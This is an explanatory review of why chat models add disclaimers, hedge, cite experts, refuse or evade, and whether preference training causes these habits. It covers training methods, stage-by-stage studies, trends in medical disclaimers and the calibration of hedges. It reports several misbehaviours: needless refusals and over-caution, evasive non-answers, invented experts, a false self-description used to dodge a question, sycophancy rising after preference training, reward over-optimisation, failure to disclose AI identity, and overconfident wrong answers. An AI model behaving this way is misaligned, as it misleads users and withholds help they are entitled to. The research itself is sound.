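# Disclaimers, Hedging, Appeals to Authority and Topic Avoidance in Chat Models, and Whether Preference Training Causes Them

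## What are these response patterns, and how is a chat model trained?

Chat models are computer programs that answer questions and carry out written requests in conversation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. Each begins as a language model, which learns from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues, and becomes a chat model through further training. People who use several of these products tend to notice the same habits in all of them. The models open answers with "As an AI", qualify heavily, cite unnamed experts, survey opinions when the user wanted a verdict, and decline to discuss some subjects. A popular explanation is that human raters gave cautious answers higher scores during training, and the models learned caution from those scores.

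An early example comes from InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its text predictor GPT-3 in 2022, some months before ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes InstructGPT's answer to the question "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?"

The four-sentence response begins with a disclaimer that there is no clear answer, though many theories exist. It then claims that "some experts believe" eating a sock helps the brain out of its altered state, while others think it refuels the body after a demanding exercise. It adds more theories without attributing them to anyone, and ends with a caveat that no hard scientific evidence supports any of this and that it is up to each individual to decide why eating socks matters to them. The experts are fictitious, and the response omits the one useful reply, that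 there is no reason to eat socks. The hedging is also misplaced, because it applies only to the explanations for sock-eating and not to the premise that it is important.

GPT-3 itself, given the same question, produced a mock catechism in which eating socks is a taste of enlightenment and the true flavour of the awakened mind turns out to be smelly feet. That is no more accurate, but it contains no experts and no hedging. The contrast makes it tempting to conclude that training on ratings put them there. Ouyang and colleagues, however, chose the question to show a weakness, and gave GPT-3 no prompt that would set it up to answer questions. They also filed the socks answer under a different fault, going along with a false premise. Their example of excessive hedging was InstructGPT's reply about a cannonball fired at a pumpkin, which began by ruling out any accurate prediction when the pumpkin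 would very likely explode. (They suspected that their own instructions to raters, which favoured humility, were partly to blame.)

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, put the socks question to its own model, which it had also trained on human preferences. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, generated 17 answers to each question and printed the one with the middle score. Their model rejected the premise, then made up an internet meme in which people photograph themselves eating socks to mock new-age spirituality. Two models with broadly similar training failed in different ways, so identifying the cause takes better evidence than a memorable answer.

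### The patterns

The table illustrates the patterns with invented answers to the question "Should our town close its high street to cars?" Refusal and evasion form a single family because both leave the request unmet.

| Pattern | Definition | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | A statement about the speaker's nature or limits | "As an AI, I don't have personal views on town planning." |
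| Hedge | Wording that weakens commitment to a claim | "It might help some shops, though a lot depends on the town." |
| Authority appeal | Support for a claim by reference to experts, institutions or consensus instead of reasons | "Experts agree that car-free streets are good for trade." |
| Reframing | An answer to a different question from the one asked | "Supporters point to cleaner air, while opponents worry about access." |
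| Refusal | An answer that declines the request | "I can't advise on local political decisions." |
| Evasion | An answer that neither declines the request nor addresses it | "High streets have a long and fascinating history!" |

None of these patterns is a fault in itself. "It will probably rain" is the right wording when rain is probable. Whether a model hedges too much depends on its calibration, which is how closely the confidence an answer expresses matches how often such answers are right. A survey of opinions still counts as reframing if the user asked for a verdict, even though the survey may serve the user better.

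Real answers can combine these patterns. When Bai and colleagues asked their model whether Democrats or Republicans are better, it gave a disclaimer ("I'm just an artificial intelligence assistant") and refused to take a side. When asked about shoplifting, it refused and added a false disclaimer that it was a chatbot for simple product queries. It evaded the question "Should I join ISIS?" by replying only "I'm sorry, I don't understand the question", although the question is clear.

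A search for the exact phrase "As an AI" would miss all three replies, although the first two contain disclaimers. Automated graders can also miss evasion. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which OpenAI's GPT-5 graded pairs of political answers for even-handedness. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair even though one answer, while helpful and neutral in tone, did not engage with the request at all. Counts of evasion therefore depend heavily on the method used to detect it.

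### From text predictor to chat model

A base model has learned only to predict text. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, completes the sentence with George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops. Post-training is everything developers do to turn a base model into a chat model.

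It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The model still learns by predicting the next word, but on a different kind of text. For InstructGPT, about 40 OpenAI contractors wrote examples, and the set covered some 13,000 prompts. The fully published recipe for Tülu 3 uses around a million examples, most of them generated by other models such as GPT-4o. If the examples contain "As an AI language model", the new model learns the phrase directly, even if no rater ever preferred it. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned purely with reinforcement learning, without example answers, after a preparatory step that they liken to simple prompting.

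Preference training works from comparisons. Raters see several answers to one prompt and rank them; at OpenAI they ranked between four and nine at a time, for 33,000 prompts, and any two raters agreed on about 73% of comparisons. A ranking gives the order of the answers and nothing about the distances between them. To turn the choices into numbers, developers assume that each answer has a hidden score r, and that a higher score makes a win more likely without guaranteeing it. This is the Bradley-Terry model:

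P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a score means nothing on its own. The developers then train a reward model, a language model altered to output a single number, so that its scores make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

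The chat model next produces answers of its own, and reinforcement learning adjusts it towards answers that score well. The aim is to raise the reward while staying close to the starting model, which is normally the product of supervised fine-tuning. In symbols, training looks for the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, E is the average over prompts and answers, and π₀ is the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's spread of answers has moved from the old one and is zero when the two are identical. The number β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain why anyone would pay it: the reward model is accurate only for answers like those the raters saw, and without the penalty the chat model could collapse into repeating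 a few high-scoring answers.

They also restate a known solution to this problem, and it matters a good deal for the question of where habits come from. The best possible π gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

At its theoretical optimum, preference training reweights the answers that the starting model would already have written. This can turn a slight preference among raters into a large change in the model. As an invented example, suppose that raters pick a hedged answer over a blunt one 55% of the time, all else being equal, which gives a score gap of about 0.2. Suppose also that the starting model hedges in 10% of its answers and that β is 0.1. The odds of a hedged answer then rise by a factor of exp(0.2 / 0.1), or about 7.4, and the share of hedged answers rises to roughly 45%. But if the starting model hedged only once in ten thousand answers,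 the trained model would still hedge less than once in a thousand. The result therefore depends heavily on how often the model already hedged after the earlier stages of training.

Actual training only approximates this optimum, and developers differ over the penalty. Bai and colleagues set its weight at 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

Rafailov and colleagues used the same solution to develop a simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO trains the model directly on the pairs, making the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to the starting model. Many open models now use DPO, often followed by a further round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The source of the preferences has changed too. In the current pipeline for Olmo 3, an open model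 from the Allen Institute for AI, 125,000 of the preference pairs come from the judgements of a GPT model and another 125,000 from a rule of thumb about which answer should be better.

Character training aims to give a model a personality that the developer has described in writing. Anthropic introduced it with Claude 3 in 2024 and defines it as reinforcement learning that rewards responses closer to a set of predefined "traits", some of which concern political even-handedness. Anthropic now links the technique to Claude's constitution, which sets out the values the company wants the model to have.

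Character training can use the same methods as preference training, but its target comes from a written description rather than from raters' preferences. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of character training in *Open Character Training*, and it uses preference pairs. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas. A teacher model that was given these statements wrote the preferred answers, and the model being trained, which was not given them, wrote the rejected ones. After DPO on these pairs, they used supervised fine-tuning on 12,000 transcripts in which the model described itself or talked with a copy of itself.

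Their results also show that the wording of a refusal can change while the decision to refuse stays the same. When asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama 3.1 8B chat model answered, "I can't help with that." The sarcastic version refused with a joke about the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the poetic version refused with an image of rivers carving stone.

The final influence on a chat model's responses is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator of a service places before the conversation. It changes the model's behaviour without changing the model itself. Operators use it to supply the date, set a tone or patch a fault, and users normally never see it. Anthropic has found that it can change Claude's responses substantially, but not reliably. A commercial chatbot's answers therefore reflect both the model and its system prompt.

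### Three claims that are easy to run together

A pattern is a behavioural signature of a chat model if the model shows it more often than its own base model does on the same prompts. The complaint that "training on ratings made chatbots evasive" bundles this idea with two others, and each of the three claims needs its own test:

- The pattern is common. A count of chat models' answers is enough to test this.
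- Post-training adds the pattern. This needs a comparison between the chat model and its base model.
- Preference training in particular adds the pattern. This needs a comparison between the same model just before that stage and just after it.

InstructGPT differs from GPT-3 in supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training, so comparing even a large and fair sample of their answers could not show that preference training causes these response patterns.

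Comparing chat models with base models is difficult because base models often fail to answer questions at all. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) addresses this by showing the base model three worked examples before each question. The base model may copy the style of those examples, so the study runs one version with their original lists and emphasis and another with both removed. If the examples contained disclaimers or hedges, the base model would probably copy those too.

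To test whether preference training causes these patterns, researchers need the intermediate versions of a model, which most companies don't release. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a release that includes every stage, checkpoint and item of training data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) uses this access to show that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement, meaning undue agreement with the user, more than doubles after the preference-training stage (DPO) and stays up afterwards. Within that stage, training on the GPT-judged pairs alone leads to less of this behaviour than training on the rule-of-thumb pairs. So even when preference training is clearly the stage responsible, the choice of data affects how much of a habit the model acquires.

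Lambert lists "As an AI language model", hedging and needless refusals among the common signs that early chat models had chased their reward too far, but treats it as an open question which errors in training produce them. On needless refusals Lambert goes further and calls it inaccurate to blame the training method, given the part played by developers' data guidelines and by system prompts. Four other causes could account for some or all of the patterns:

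- Example answers for supervised fine-tuning may already contain them.
- Developers may ask for them in written rules.
- Operators may add them through the system prompt.
- The base model may have learned them from chatbot text in its training data.

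## When do chat models say "As an AI", and is it becoming rarer?

A chat model may say "As an AI" just to identify itself as a machine, to deny having opinions or feelings, to warn that its knowledge stops at a certain date ("As of my last knowledge update"), or, in answers about health, to add that it is not a doctor. Most of these statements are plainly true of any chat model, but denials of feelings are contested. Researchers have mostly counted these four kinds of statement separately, with very different results.

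### The catchphrase and its spread

When it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) admitted that the model kept restating that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. The company blamed trainers' preference for longer answers that look more comprehensive, along with over-optimisation, which means raising the reward model's score past the point where higher scores mean better answers. This is close to the popular explanation, and OpenAI was best placed to know. However, it was explaining long-windedness and repeated phrases together, and a preference for long answers explains padding better than it explains one particular phrase. The phrase could also have come from the example conversations that OpenAI's trainers wrote, playing both the user and the assistant.

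ChatGPT included the phrase "as an ai language model" in its refusals, and careless users published it. For *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched Twitter for the phrase between October 2022 and late April 2023 and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 of the accounts by hand. About three quarters probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's output, and the rest were probably bots that had posted a refusal by accident. They followed links in some of the bots' tweets to a network of 1,140 accounts, most of which promoted cryptocurrency.

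The phrase also appeared in academic journals. Retraction Watch's *Signs of undeclared ChatGPT use in papers mounting* (2023) reported that the research-integrity investigator Guillaume Cabanac had found "As an AI language model, I" in nine papers. 404 Media's *Scientific Journals Are Publishing Papers With AI-Generated Text* found several more containing "As of my last knowledge update". Glynn's *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature* (2024) analysed a collection of such cases, most of which were identified through similar phrases.

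These counts depend on how many people used ChatGPT and how carefully they proofread, so they can't show how often a model produces the phrase.

### Where the formula comes from

In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) instead searched training text for the phrase, focusing mainly on OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3 whose developer also publishes its training data. "As an AI language model" appears about 0.28 times per billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in Dolma, a large collection of mostly web text that stands in for the base model's training data. It appears about 2,664 times per billion in the example answers for supervised fine-tuning and about 4,907 times per billion in the preference data. An older collection, the Pile, doesn't contain the phrase.

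These rates work out to roughly 700 occurrences in all of Dolma and 1,700 in the example answers. Because Dolma is about 4,000 times larger, the phrase was very rare in the base model's training data and far more common in the fine-tuning data, where it always appeared in an example of how an assistant talks.

Šekrst then asked the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 the same questions about inner life after each stage of training, in several forms, including direct questions and stories about a chatbot.

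| Measure | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks of itself as an AI, all question forms | 1.8% | 31.1% | 33.5% | 33.8% |
| Claims an inner life when asked directly | 30.0% | 25.2% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| Denies an inner life when asked directly | 41.2% | 44.0% | 61.2% | 58.8% |
| Probability of "feelings" after "As an AI language model, I don't have" | 0.1% | 24.6% | 23.1% | 21.3% |

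Supervised fine-tuning introduced the phrase "As an AI", and preference training hardly changed how often the model used it. Preference training did halve the model's claims to an inner life and increase its denials of one. For this model, then, the popular explanation that preference training causes these habits is partly right about the denials but mostly wrong about the phrase.

The preference data is full of the phrase, but training on it had only a small effect on how often the model used it. That would be expected if the phrase was about equally common in preferred and rejected answers, because the model learns from the differences between them, but Šekrst's count doesn't separate the two. The result comes from one small model and one set of training data, and Šekrst warns against assuming that it holds for the largest commercial models.

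The learned habit of speaking as an AI depends heavily on format. Chat software wraps each message in hidden markers that show whose turn it is. When Šekrst gave the released model plain text without these markers, the share of answers in which it spoke as an AI fell from 33.8% to 5.2%. Without the markers, the model mostly went back to writing like the base model.

### Denials of feelings and preferences

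When Šekrst asked the released OLMo 2 "Are you conscious?", it said no in 23 of 25 attempts, usually with the "As an AI language model" formula. When asked for a one-word answer without hedging, it said no 15 times and yes nine times. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious 19 times out of 25. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 cases, with riverside walks and jogging. The question "What is it like to be a toaster?" also produced eight denials. Šekrst concludes that neither the denials nor the claims are evidence about what goes on inside the model, since both depend on the wording of the prompt.

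Larger models vary widely by developer. In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, DeTure (2026) analysed 4,595 conversations with 115 models. Each model chose a creative-writing prompt for its own enjoyment, wrote the piece, and then filled in a questionnaire about the quality of its thinking. The models denied having preferences in 11.4% of the opening answers and denied having experiences in 18.0% of the questionnaires. Of the 115 models, 84 had denial rates of 25% or less on both measures.

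Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models issued denials 82–95% of the time in both the opening answers and the questionnaires. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 went from 5% in the opening answers to 85% in the questionnaires, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 50%. Meta's Llama models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly ever issued a denial. Differences this large between companies suggest deliberate choices. Anthropic, for example, has asked Claude in written guidance to express uncertainty on the subject. The figures are approximate because an AI judge labelled the answers, and DeTure concedes that the labels can fail to separate "the question is genuinely uncertain" from a flat no.

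DeTure regards the denials as trained misrepresentation, and argues that a model taught to misreport its own states can't be trusted to report on anything else about itself. That argument holds only if the denials are false, or at least contradict something inside the model. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, tested for such a contradiction by asking Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models more than a hundred questions about consciousness and experience, then checking the answers with classifiers trained on the models' internal activity. The models consistently denied being sentient, and the classifiers gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful.

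Llama models rarely issued denials when DeTure invited them to choose a writing prompt and rate their own thinking, but did so consistently when Kaiser and Enderby asked them about sentience. A model's denial rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which questions it was asked.

### The fall in medical disclaimers

The best evidence of change over time concerns health. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, *npj Digital Medicine*, October 2025) tested successive models from five developers.

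The researchers assembled 500 questions that patients commonly type into search engines and symptom checkers, with 100 on each of five subjects: symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medication safety, mental health, and test results. They also used 1,500 images (500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions), each with a simple question such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?" Between late February and mid-April 2025, they gave each item three times to every model that could handle it.

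The study counted a disclaimer only if the answer explicitly said that the model is not a licensed medical professional and that its answer is no substitute for professional advice. In practice, the researchers searched for variations of phrases such as "I am an AI" and "I am not qualified to give medical advice", and reviewed answers by hand. They did not count advice to consult a doctor, because it doesn't describe the model's own limits. This makes the study the closest thing to a history of the "As an AI" formula, at least in medicine.

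By this measure, 26.3% of answers to health questions from 2022 models included a disclaimer, falling to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. For images, the reported average fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The table shows the change by developer, with the range across the three types of image.

| Developer | Health questions | Medical images |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo 26.3%, GPT-4 16.5%, GPT-4 Turbo 14.7%, GPT-4.5 0% | GPT-4 Turbo 12–34%, GPT-4.5 0% |
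| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash 57.2%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.1% | Gemini 1.5 Flash 34–57%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 26–69% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus 7.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.5%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.8% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 15–24%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0–3% |
| xAI | Grok Beta 6%, Grok 3 0% | Grok Beta 3–22%, Grok 3 0% |

(The fifth developer, DeepSeek, took part only in the tests with written questions.)

The overall decline is convincing for written questions, but the smooth yearly pattern is less so. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only model in the 2022 group, and the researchers tested it in 2025, so its answers may differ from those that users saw in 2022. Gemini 1.5 Flash alone contributes more than six of the 7.5 percentage points in the 2024 average, if that year's nine models count equally, as the models in the other years evidently do. The researchers fitted their trend line, a drop of 8.1 points a year,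 to just these four yearly averages.

The headline figure of 1.05% for images is harder to accept, because counting the four 2025 models equally gives an average of about 10%. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin photographs. Google's rate for chest X-rays rose between the two Flash models. The fall at OpenAI is much clearer, because the study includes three versions of GPT-4o from a single year. Their rate for mammograms fell from 11.7% in May 2024 to 1.7% in August and zero in November.

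Disclaimer rates varied by subject. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave disclaimers in 80.7% of answers on mental health and 0.3% on medication safety, even though a warning might matter when drugs interact dangerously. For images, models were more likely to add a disclaimer when the scan showed something serious. Models that read the images more accurately also gave fewer disclaimers, but accuracy may not be the cause, since newer models tend to be more accurate and might have dropped disclaimers for some other reason.

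### What counts as a disclaimer

A broader definition gives almost the opposite result. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) gave 227 real patient queries to four models in July 2025 and scored the 908 answers on a five-point scale, from no disclaimer to urgent advice to see a professional. The models advised seeing a professional in 97% of the answers, and fewer than 1% contained neither a disclaimer nor a referral. The advice was more urgent for more urgent cases.

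Grok 3, which appears in both studies, gave no disclaimers by Sharma and colleagues' definition, but 89% of its answers in Reis and colleagues' study contained an explicit or urgent referral. The questions differed, but most of the gap is probably because the studies counted different things. By mid-2025, chat models had largely stopped telling patients "I am not a doctor", but they still advised them to see a doctor.

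*Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of questions about low back pain, reports health disclaimers in 82.8% of 250 written answers, including every one from the newer models ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. This is far higher than the 1.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but a looser definition of disclaimers is a more likely explanation than a real reversal. For questions with images, the overall rate was 28%, and neither ChatGPT 5 nor Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave any disclaimers.

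Developers have meanwhile advertised models that add fewer caveats. In March 2026, OpenAI promised fewer disclaimers and less moralising before an answer (*GPT‑5.3 Instant*, 2026), after users complained that the previous model was overly cautious and preachy. In the company's example, a user asks for help with trajectory calculations for long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 Instant opened with a long explanation of what it couldn't help with, while GPT-5.3 Instant asked for the arrow's weight and started on the physics. OpenAI gave no figures for how much rarer disclaimers had become.

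### What the fall means for preference training

Preference training does not inevitably produce disclaimers, since they have become rarer while developers have continued to use it. Olmo 3's published recipe still includes preference training, and OpenAI credits user feedback for the changes in GPT-5.3 Instant. This evidence is consistent with a weaker claim, that preference training produces disclaimers when raters favour them and removes them when raters don't.

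In theory, preference training could quickly reverse a rise in disclaimers. With the settings from the previous section's invented example, a 55–45 preference against disclaimers would cut their rate from 26% to about 5%. Developers could get a similar result by removing the phrase from their example answers or rewriting their guidelines. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell which changes caused the fall.

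Some changes may not involve retraining. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* found that medical warnings and refusals to recommend a remedy clustered by chatbot and by date more than by the patient's complaint, and attributes this to modifications of the chatbots. Editing a system prompt could have the same effect overnight.

### Do disclaimers help?

Sharma and colleagues think the decline makes models less safe. They argue that even a highly accurate model can't replace professional advice, that fluent answers invite too much trust, and that developers should make disclaimers compulsory in all medical answers. Gregory reported in the Guardian (*Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*) that Google gives too little prominence to warnings that the AI-generated medical advice in its search results may be wrong.

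The evidence that disclaimers change behaviour is mixed. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021) reports an experiment with voice assistants like Siri and Alexa. Participants randomly assigned to hear a message telling them not to act on the advice before talking to a physician were significantly more likely to contact a health professional. Because the message was mainly a referral, the result supports the kind of warning chat models still give more than the "I am an AI" statements they no longer make.

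Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 invented medical conversations, seven of them with disclaimers. The disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. The conversations also differed in accuracy and tone, and everyone saw them in the same order, so the study can't isolate the disclaimers' effect. However, 36% of participants judged a piece of inaccurate advice about headaches to be accurate, which suggests that people might need some help evaluating medical advice.

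A warning is most useful if it appears when the answer is risky. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested whether disclaimers do this, using ten fictional eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, how often a case drew disclaimers was almost unrelated to how often it drew potentially harmful answers, so a patient would have learned almost nothing about an answer's safety from whether it had a disclaimer.

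New York and California have adopted rules requiring chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not human. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo criticised such policies in a February 2026 opinion paper, described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They point out that people in relationships with chatbots already know they are talking to a machine and become attached anyway. They fear that reminding isolated people that their one source of support isn't human could deepen their loneliness and, in the most extreme cases, contribute to suicidal thoughts.

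Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also suggest that reminders could strengthen attachment, because people confide in chatbots precisely because they are not human. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment that provides some evidence against this. Participants disclosed modestly more when the chatbot was introduced as human, even though they knew it was not. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo do not oppose all reminders, and call for research into when to give them.

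Their argument applies to people who know they are talking to an AI, and not everyone does. *RealityTest (2026)* cites research in which listeners correctly identified AI-generated speech only 60% of the time. One alternative to constant reminders is for a model to answer truthfully when someone asks whether it is an AI. *Disclosure By Design (2026)* sets out rules for this, meant to preserve role-play while letting users check when they are unsure.

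Current models don't reliably disclose that they are AIs. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas (2025)* tested 16 openly available models on questions about their knowledge and expertise, collecting 19,200 responses. Some models that readily acknowledged being an AI under neutral instructions did so far less often when told to act as a professional, and models that disclosed it in one professional role did not always do so in another.

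## Do chat models hedge more than their uncertainty warrants?

People who complain that chat models hedge too much may have any of three habits in mind:

- The model expresses real uncertainty about a fact: "I think the bridge opened in 1932, but I'm not sure."
- The model adds a caveat however confident it is: "The bridge opened in 1932, though you may want to check an official source."
- The model declines to commit itself on a question of value: "Whether the bridge is ugly is a matter of taste."

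Calibration applies only to hedges about facts, because only factual answers can be checked to see how often they are right. A routine caveat doesn't indicate how confident the model is, though it may still be useful, for example when it warns about a dangerous chemical. A model that won't say whether a bridge is ugly isn't miscalibrated, because the question has no correct answer to check against. The refusal may still be frustrating, or unfair if the model judges some groups and spares others.

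Researchers don't always separate expressions of uncertainty from other kinds of hedging. *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of political neutrality, uses a five-point hedging scale that counts opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty and caveats. An essay can therefore get the same score for conceding the other side's best point as for expressing uncertainty about its own facts.

The distinction matters because the same model can seem noncommittal about opinions and overconfident about facts. In May 2026, *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models added a safety caveat to 91% of their answers to harmless questions, such as why one should never mix bleach and ammonia, and gave balanced answers to 68% of clearly worded opinion questions. Yet when they got a fact wrong, they gave no hedge 75% of the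 time.

### Hedging too much and too little at once

Suppose a model answers 100 factual questions and gets 80 right. It states 60 answers plainly, and readers take those as certain. It puts "possibly" in front of the other 40, and readers take those as having a 50% chance of being right. The hedges, however, fall mostly on answers that don't need them:

| Wording | Answers | Right | Confidence readers infer | Accuracy |
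|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 40 | 36 | 50% | 90% |
| Plain | 60 | 44 | 100% | 73% |

This model hedges 40 answers, twice as many as it gets wrong, and 36 of those hedged answers are right. It is also overconfident, since it doesn't hedge 16 of its 20 wrong answers. Readers infer an average confidence of 80%, which is exactly the model's accuracy, so comparing the averages would not reveal either problem.

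A common measure of calibration, the expected calibration error, does reveal the problem. It groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in group m and n is the total. Here the error is 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.27, or about 0.32. Dropping every hedge would reduce it to 0.20, so these hedges are worse than none. But if the model put the same 40 hedges on its 20 mistakes and on 20 of its right answers, the error would be zero.

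Researchers also measure discrimination, usually with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer sounds more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The invented model scores 0.375, and moving its hedges would raise its score to 0.875.

Well-calibrated hedges are not necessarily useful. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and attaches 60% confidence to every answer. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its hedges don't help anyone decide which answers to check.

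Yona and colleagues also doubt that any model can perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The confidence signals that researchers extract from models, for example by asking the same question repeatedly and comparing the answers, mostly reach an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In a simulation with a typical signal, a model that withheld its doubtful answers had to discard 52% of its right ones to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. Yona and colleagues would rather have the model give its doubtful answers with a hedge that reflects how likely it is to contradict itself if asked again.

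### What the models of 2023 did

The best-known evidence is now mainly of historical interest. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, between June and November 2023, using 284 multiple-choice questions from a benchmark that covers 57 subjects.

With no special instruction, only about 5% of answers contained any wording about confidence, whether certain or doubtful. The format probably contributed, because a model can answer a multiple-choice question with just "The answer is B." Instructions to express certainty raised the share to 65%. Across all the prompts with added instructions, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt.

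On factual questions, the models hedged too little. Only 53% of the answers they marked as certain were right, compared with 32% of those they marked as doubtful and the 25% expected from guessing. The wording therefore carried some information, and most of the hedges were warranted. Zhou and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to human raters' dislike of uncertain wording, which is the opposite of the popular explanation that raters reward caution.

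### How people read a hedge

The same researchers tested how people respond to this wording. They showed 25 people questions about the capitals of little-known countries and only the opening words of a reply from an AI called Marvin, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's". Participants chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the opening was confident, and almost as often when it was plain, like "The answer is". When Marvin hedged, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time.

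Readers thus treated plain statements as confident ones. By that standard, nearly everything the models of 2023 said implied confidence.

Three more groups of 25 played 50 rounds with full answers and feedback. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. When Marvin's wording matched its accuracy, participants' decisions were 97% accurate on average.

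For another group, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Accuracy was 76% in those rounds and rose to only 86% in the remaining 30, even though Marvin's wording was reliable by then. Five needless hedges did more harm at first, reducing accuracy to 66%, but it later rose to 98%. In this game, only false confidence did lasting harm. The groups were small, though, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to screen out people who weren't trying.

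A larger experiment suggests that hedges can help even when they are no more common on wrong answers than on right ones. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right half the time. In two conditions, the engine hedged on half its answers, right and wrong alike. People who saw "I'm not sure, but it seems..." agreed with the engine less often and gave more correct answers than people who saw no hedges, apparently because they accepted fewer of its mistakes. Impersonal wording such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

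The benefit of hedging probably depends on how unreliable the system is. If half of its answers are wrong, almost any encouragement to check them is worthwhile, but if 95% are right, the same hedges would mostly waste people's time.

### Measurements since 2025

Later studies find that too many of the wrong factual answers from newer models still sound confident. However, some models can now hedge much more accurately when told to.

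Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, asked people to rate how confident thousands of hedged sentences sounded, then trained a small model to score new answers the same way. The table shows how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones (AUROC) on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions of which GPT-5 mini gets only about 20% right.

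| Model | Default wording | Told to hedge when unsure | Asked for a confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

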